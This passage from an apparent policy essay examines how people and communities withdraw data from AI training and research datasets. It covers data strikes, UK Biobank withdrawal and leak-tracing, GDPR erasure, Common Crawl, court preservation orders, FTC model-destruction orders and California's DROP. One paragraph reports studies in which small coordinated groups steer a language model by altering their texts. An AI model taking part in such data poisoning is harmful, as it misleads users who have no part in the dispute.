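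A strike works better if the right people join. *Data Leverage* suggests recruiting heavy users or targeting one part of a service, such as recommendations for a single genre of film. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the people who leave are those whose departure changes the model most, as with the 108 defaulters. But real strikers rarely know whose data matter most.

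Strikes are most promising where a small group supplies most of the data. If a language has few written texts, its speakers could seriously limit how well a model handles it by withholding their data, but they would also get worse service in their own language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has avoided that choice by building its own language tools.

Some groups alter their data instead of withholding it. In experiments with CVs from a freelancing site, Moritz Hardt and colleagues found that very small groups could steer a language model by all making the same change to their texts. But in *Sync or Sink*, Karan (2025) found that poor coordination could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%, and that a group twice as large but four times as disorganised could do worse than the smaller one. Altering data is protest rather than withdrawal, since the participants'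 texts stay in the dataset. It can also mislead users who have no part in the dispute.

Both kinds of action have a free-rider problem, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. Marit would benefit from a successful strike even if she did nothing, and whether she joined would hardly affect the result. Few people change a default setting even for their own sake, so organisers can't expect half of a chatbot's users to leave.

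### Who speaks for the group

A group can withdraw only if someone has the authority to decide for it. A tribal council has a stronger claim to that authority than most bodies, but its authority may not extend to all of the tribe's citizens. About 71% of tribal citizens in the United States live outside tribal lands, partly because past federal policies moved them to cities. Tribes can regulate research on their own land, but it is unclear who should approve a study that recruits their citizens in Chicago.

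Participants in the workshop that Beans and colleagues describe did not think individual rights outweigh harm to the group. One suggested that a council publish its position on a study and let citizens in cities decide for themselves. This respects people who disagree with their leaders, but in a small tribe the few who take part may reveal information about those who refused.

Under Norway's rule, researchers need consent from both the individual and the committee, so a Sámi person can always refuse but can't join a study the committee rejects. That is a real loss for someone who hopes the research will help with an illness. The restriction is easier to justify because the committee has power only over research on the Sámi as a group or in areas where many Sámi live, not over every study that includes a Sámi volunteer. A similar limit would suit AI. A community could refuse the use of its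 archives to build a model of its language, but it shouldn't be able to stop a member from letting a company train on her own chats.

Marit's 10,000 borrowers have no council. The bank's software grouped them, they don't know one another, and some benefit from the score that counts against others. A consumer organisation could speak for them in public, but it would have no good claim to withdraw their data without asking them. For groups like this, collective withdrawal doesn't work, and elected legislators are better placed to decide which predictions a bank may use.

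## Checking that a withdrawal was carried out

A community that withdraws recordings it licensed to a developer, or a user who withdraws her chats, has to trust the developer to stop using them. Marit can see that a setting has changed, but she can't look inside the company's training sets. Biobank participants can't inspect researchers' computers either, so biobanks have had to work out how to pass a withdrawal on to everyone who holds the data.

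### How a biobank removes one person

UK Biobank gives each participant an identifier that it never shares. Researchers receive health data under other codes, which only UK Biobank can connect to a person. If a participant asks for no further use of her data, staff can find her records without telling any researcher her name.

Finding out what a participant wants can take a while. UK Biobank received 276 withdrawal requests between 23 April and 22 May 2026, after sellers had offered participants' data online. By the end of that period, 158 people had confirmed their requests, nine had changed their minds, and 109 had not given a final answer. Staff need to ask which of the three levels of withdrawal a person means, but in ordinary times researchers could keep using the data while staff wait for a reply. A biobank would do better to block new uses at once and settle the level afterwards.

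UK Biobank then has to reach the research teams. It used to email them lists of withdrawn participants' codes and leave them to delete the data. On its user forum, a researcher named Odebeatu reported that some participants had disappeared from an updated dataset and that no such list had ever arrived. Another user explained that UK Biobank's online research platform left withdrawn people out when it issued data but could not remove them from data it had already issued.

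A newer system relies less on researchers reading their email. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a removal tool that was voluntary from October 2025, with enforcement to begin on 1 April 2026. According to *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal*, a guide from DNAnexus, the company that runs the platform, a project has 90 days to act and can keep using the data in the meantime. After that, the platform deletes the files that contain the withdrawn person's data, and any analysis still running on them fails.

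If a participant left on 1 June, a slow team could therefore use her data until the end of August, even though the update takes only a day or two. The automatic deletion also covers only the files that UK Biobank issued, so researchers are presumably still responsible for any tables they have built from those files.

Blood samples raise a similar problem. A biobank can destroy the samples in its own freezers, but Melham and colleagues report UK Biobank's warning that it may be unable to trace every remnant it has sent out. They also describe a template under which a biobank keeps the signed consent form and the withdrawal as a record of the person's wishes. Under another version of the template, the biobank deletes the code that links a person to her samples. It has to do this last, because without the code nobody can find her data in the projects that still hold it.

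### Copies outside the platform

Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers between 2012 and mid-2024. They had to delete it when their projects ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download the data, and about 700 with expired agreements have never confirmed that they deleted it. Those files may still include data from people who withdrew years ago.

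UK Biobank's contracts allow it to audit these institutions, and its oversight committee recommended in June 2026 that it do so, starting where the risk is greatest. Under the terms in UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* (2026), only institutions that have met their deletion duties for finished projects can return to the platform. This should work well on institutions that want more data, but it gives those that already have what they need no reason to comply.

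The codes also helped UK Biobank trace the data that sellers had put online. Its analysts matched the codes in a seller's screenshot to a project at a particular hospital. In another case, the screenshot led to one hospital's project and the underlying dataset to another's, and nobody has explained why. Even so, few AI developers could trace a leaked file this precisely.

A leak can be traced only after someone notices it. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and it learned of this leak from an anonymous email. It is now building a system to check every file that researchers take off the platform. Checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate most of the work in 2027. Trained models will be difficult to check because a researcher could carry data out inside the weights. The oversight committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt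 a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

### What an AI developer would have to record

A chat service would need to take much the same steps as a biobank.

| Step | Biobank | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Find the person's data | A key links her to her codes | An account number stays attached to her chats in each training set |
| Tell everyone who has a copy | Notice to each research project | Notice to contractors, partners and buyers |
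| Destroy the data | Samples, files and linked records | Chats, memories, training copies and, in time, backups |
| Remember the refusal | A minimal record, kept apart from the research data | A list that the company checks before each training run |
| Say what remains | Finished analyses and lost remnants | Trained models and published datasets |

A developer that removes names and account numbers from chats before training may already be unable to take the first step. Removing them protects users if the data leak, but it also means the company can't find Marit's chats when she withdraws. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days already excludes those it has de-identified and detached from an account. A biobank avoids this problem by replacing names with codes and protecting the key that links them. Chat services could do the same until they have finalized a training set, then delete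 the key.

Developers almost certainly record which datasets went into which model, because they need to repeat and compare training runs. It is less clear that they can trace a single account's data through those datasets. They disclose much less than they record. OpenAI's summary for California describes its sources in general terms. Since August 2025, EU rules have required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary that names the largest web domains they scraped. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, goes much further. It publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool shows where passages in a model's answer match that data word for word. BigCode's lookup tool does something similar for programmers. These projects use mostly public material. No company could publish everybody's chats, but it could let each user look up which models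 were trained on theirs.

Records also have to reach the people who need them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents more than 200 datasets used in research on algorithmic fairness. One of the most popular, a set of German credit records, appeared in 35 articles. Many researchers used it to test whether credit models treat men and women differently, although existing documentation showed that nobody can reliably recover the borrowers' sex from it. Researchers could also miss a warning that a borrower had withdrawn.

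If an organisation erases Marit's data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if she asks. The notice is similar to the one a biobank sends to research teams, but nobody has to confirm to Marit that the recipients acted on it.

Backups need a different method. Companies copy whole databases so that they can recover from a failure, and removing one person's data from every old copy is laborious. They can instead let backups expire on a fixed schedule. But if Marit deletes a chat in June and the company restores a backup from May, the chat returns unless the company reapplies all later deletions. The company therefore has to keep its list of deletions for longer than it keeps the backups.

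### Data that stayed after people asked

In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of campus surveillance footage. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan later examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two collections or a third collection, of faces. They found that researchers kept using the withdrawn collections through copies and through datasets and models derived from them. Neither institution had a list of everyone who held a copy, so removing the download link affected only people who did not already have the data.

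Publishers have had similar trouble with Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives billions of web pages and gives them away, including to AI developers. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that it had told publishers it was removing their articles when the articles were still in its archives. It had told a Danish group that the work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner found no sign that anyone had changed the archive's content files since 2016, and the organisation's director said the files' format does not allow deletion. Yet the public search tool returned no results for some of the publishers' sites, so anyone using it to check a removal would have concluded that the articles were gone.

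A court can also forbid a company from deleting data that it is willing to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing.

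OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI then returned to deleting chats within 30 days, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers identified. If someone deleted a chat about their divorce in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore still have a copy. The company said that it stored these logs separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them.

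Courts need power to preserve evidence, and the GDPR exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure. The users object that they had no part in the lawsuit and that the order covered tens of millions of people whose chats had nothing to do with newspapers. A smaller random sample would probably have served the publishers nearly as well. When a court overrides deletions, the company should tell users on the screen where they press "delete", and tell them again when the order ends.

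### What regulators can enforce

European regulators focused their joint enforcement work for 2025 on erasure. Data protection authorities from 32 jurisdictions took part, through either formal investigations or questionnaires. The problems the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported were mostly administrative. Organisations lacked internal procedures for handling requests, gave people too little information, and were unsure how long they could keep data. Many had difficulty with backups, and some used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. If organisations find it hard to remove a customer from a database, their assurances about far more complicated training sets deserve some scepticism.

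Regulators can fine a company that refuses, but a fine doesn't always lead to deletion. In October 2022 France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI 20 million euros and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. In 2023 the authority fined it another 5.2 million euros because it had not shown that it had complied. Clearview is American and has no office in the EU, so European regulators have little to seize. If its collection includes the photo of Marit's running club, an order from the Belgian authority might not get the photo deleted.

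The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has used a stronger remedy, ordering companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. The closest case to a failed withdrawal involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and it used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

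In 2022 a similar order required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Another in 2023 required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

Such orders remove the profit from breaking a promise, which a fine may not do. They also take the model away from everyone who relies on it. The FTC has mostly used them on narrow systems, and destroying a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over some wrongly included conversations would be a much harder decision. It is unclear how often the agency will use the remedy in future. Existing orders usually bind companies for 20 years, but in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying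 it unduly burdened AI innovation. That order did not concern deletion, but the reasoning suggests the agency is less willing to impose severe measures on AI companies.

California opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026 to make deletion easier to request. Residents can use it to send one request to all of the more than 500 registered data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Well over 100,000 people signed up in the first weeks, which is a fast start but under 1% of the state's population.

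Since 1 August 2026 brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days, delete the matching data and tell their contractors to do the same. Brokers must delete a person's data again if they obtain it again, so they keep just enough information to recognise her, as a biobank does. A broker risks a penalty of $200 a day for each request it ignores. Independent auditors will check brokers' compliance every three years starting in 2028, so for now the state depends largely on complaints and its own investigations.

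DROP has only a limited effect on AI. Brokers must now tell the state whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI, but a deletion request doesn't apply to a buyer's model. DROP also doesn't cover companies that a person deals with directly, including chat services. Still, its method would work well for AI training. If a regulator ran one list of people who refuse AI training, and developers had to check it before each training run, Marit would not have to find a separate form for every company.

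### Who can stop the use of data

An outside authority can get research on a dataset stopped. At the government's request, UK Biobank suspended its research platform on 23 April 2026 and stopped every analysis in progress. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and wasted funds. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the platform in mid-November as still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. By then an outside security firm had judged it safe. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening.

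Research ethics committees can require changes to the withdrawal process. UK Biobank needs a committee's approval, and when the committee renewed it in 2021, the letter from the Health Research Authority (2021), which oversees these committees in England, included the condition that the withdrawal form make clear that giving a reason was optional. Participants would probably not have campaigned for such a small change, but a person who thinks she must justify withdrawing may give up.

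The committee did not prevent the leak. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), UK Biobank itself decides which researchers get access, under the terms of the approval. The authority began to investigate a possible serious breach only after the leak. The review that UK Biobank commissioned was not fully independent, since all five members of the oversight committee already sat on other UK Biobank committees, although they hired an outside risk expert. Inoue proposes continuing oversight that includes audit logs, which outside reviewers could check between approvals.

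The German Covid-19 platform NUKLEUS separates these roles better. Participants can withdraw through their study doctor or by writing to a central address, and both kinds of request go to the platform's trusted third party, which coordinates deletion. According to Valentin and colleagues, if a consent form is still invalid after about three months, the third party has the data blocked and then deleted, even if the researchers want to keep them.

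Independent oversight of this kind is the research safeguard that AI most lacks. It matters more than record-keeping because a regulator that can refuse approval can also demand the records an inspector needs to check a withdrawal. Records that only the company sees give Marit no more assurance than Common Crawl's search tool gave publishers.

Europe's data protection authorities already provide part of what is needed. They are independent, hear complaints and can ban the use of data. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI brought it back with a form for objecting to training. In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to court for training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August.

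These authorities usually step in after training has begun, however, and they supervise every business in the country. Belgium's authority would pass a complaint from Marit about OpenAI to Ireland's, because the company has its European base there, and such cases can take years. Outside Europe, many people have no such authority. The missing institution would review a developer's plan for users' data before training, hear complaints about withdrawals within weeks, and have the power to delay the next training run if the developer can't show that it carried out the withdrawals.

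Such a body could test withdrawals without reading anybody's chats. Its inspectors could open 100 accounts, write a different made-up phrase in each, withdraw them all, and later search the finished training set for the phrases. If the company were missing 5% of withdrawals, the chance that the search would find none of the phrases would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The inspectors would have to make the accounts look like everyone else's, so that the company could not treat them differently. They would also have to search any copies held by contractors.
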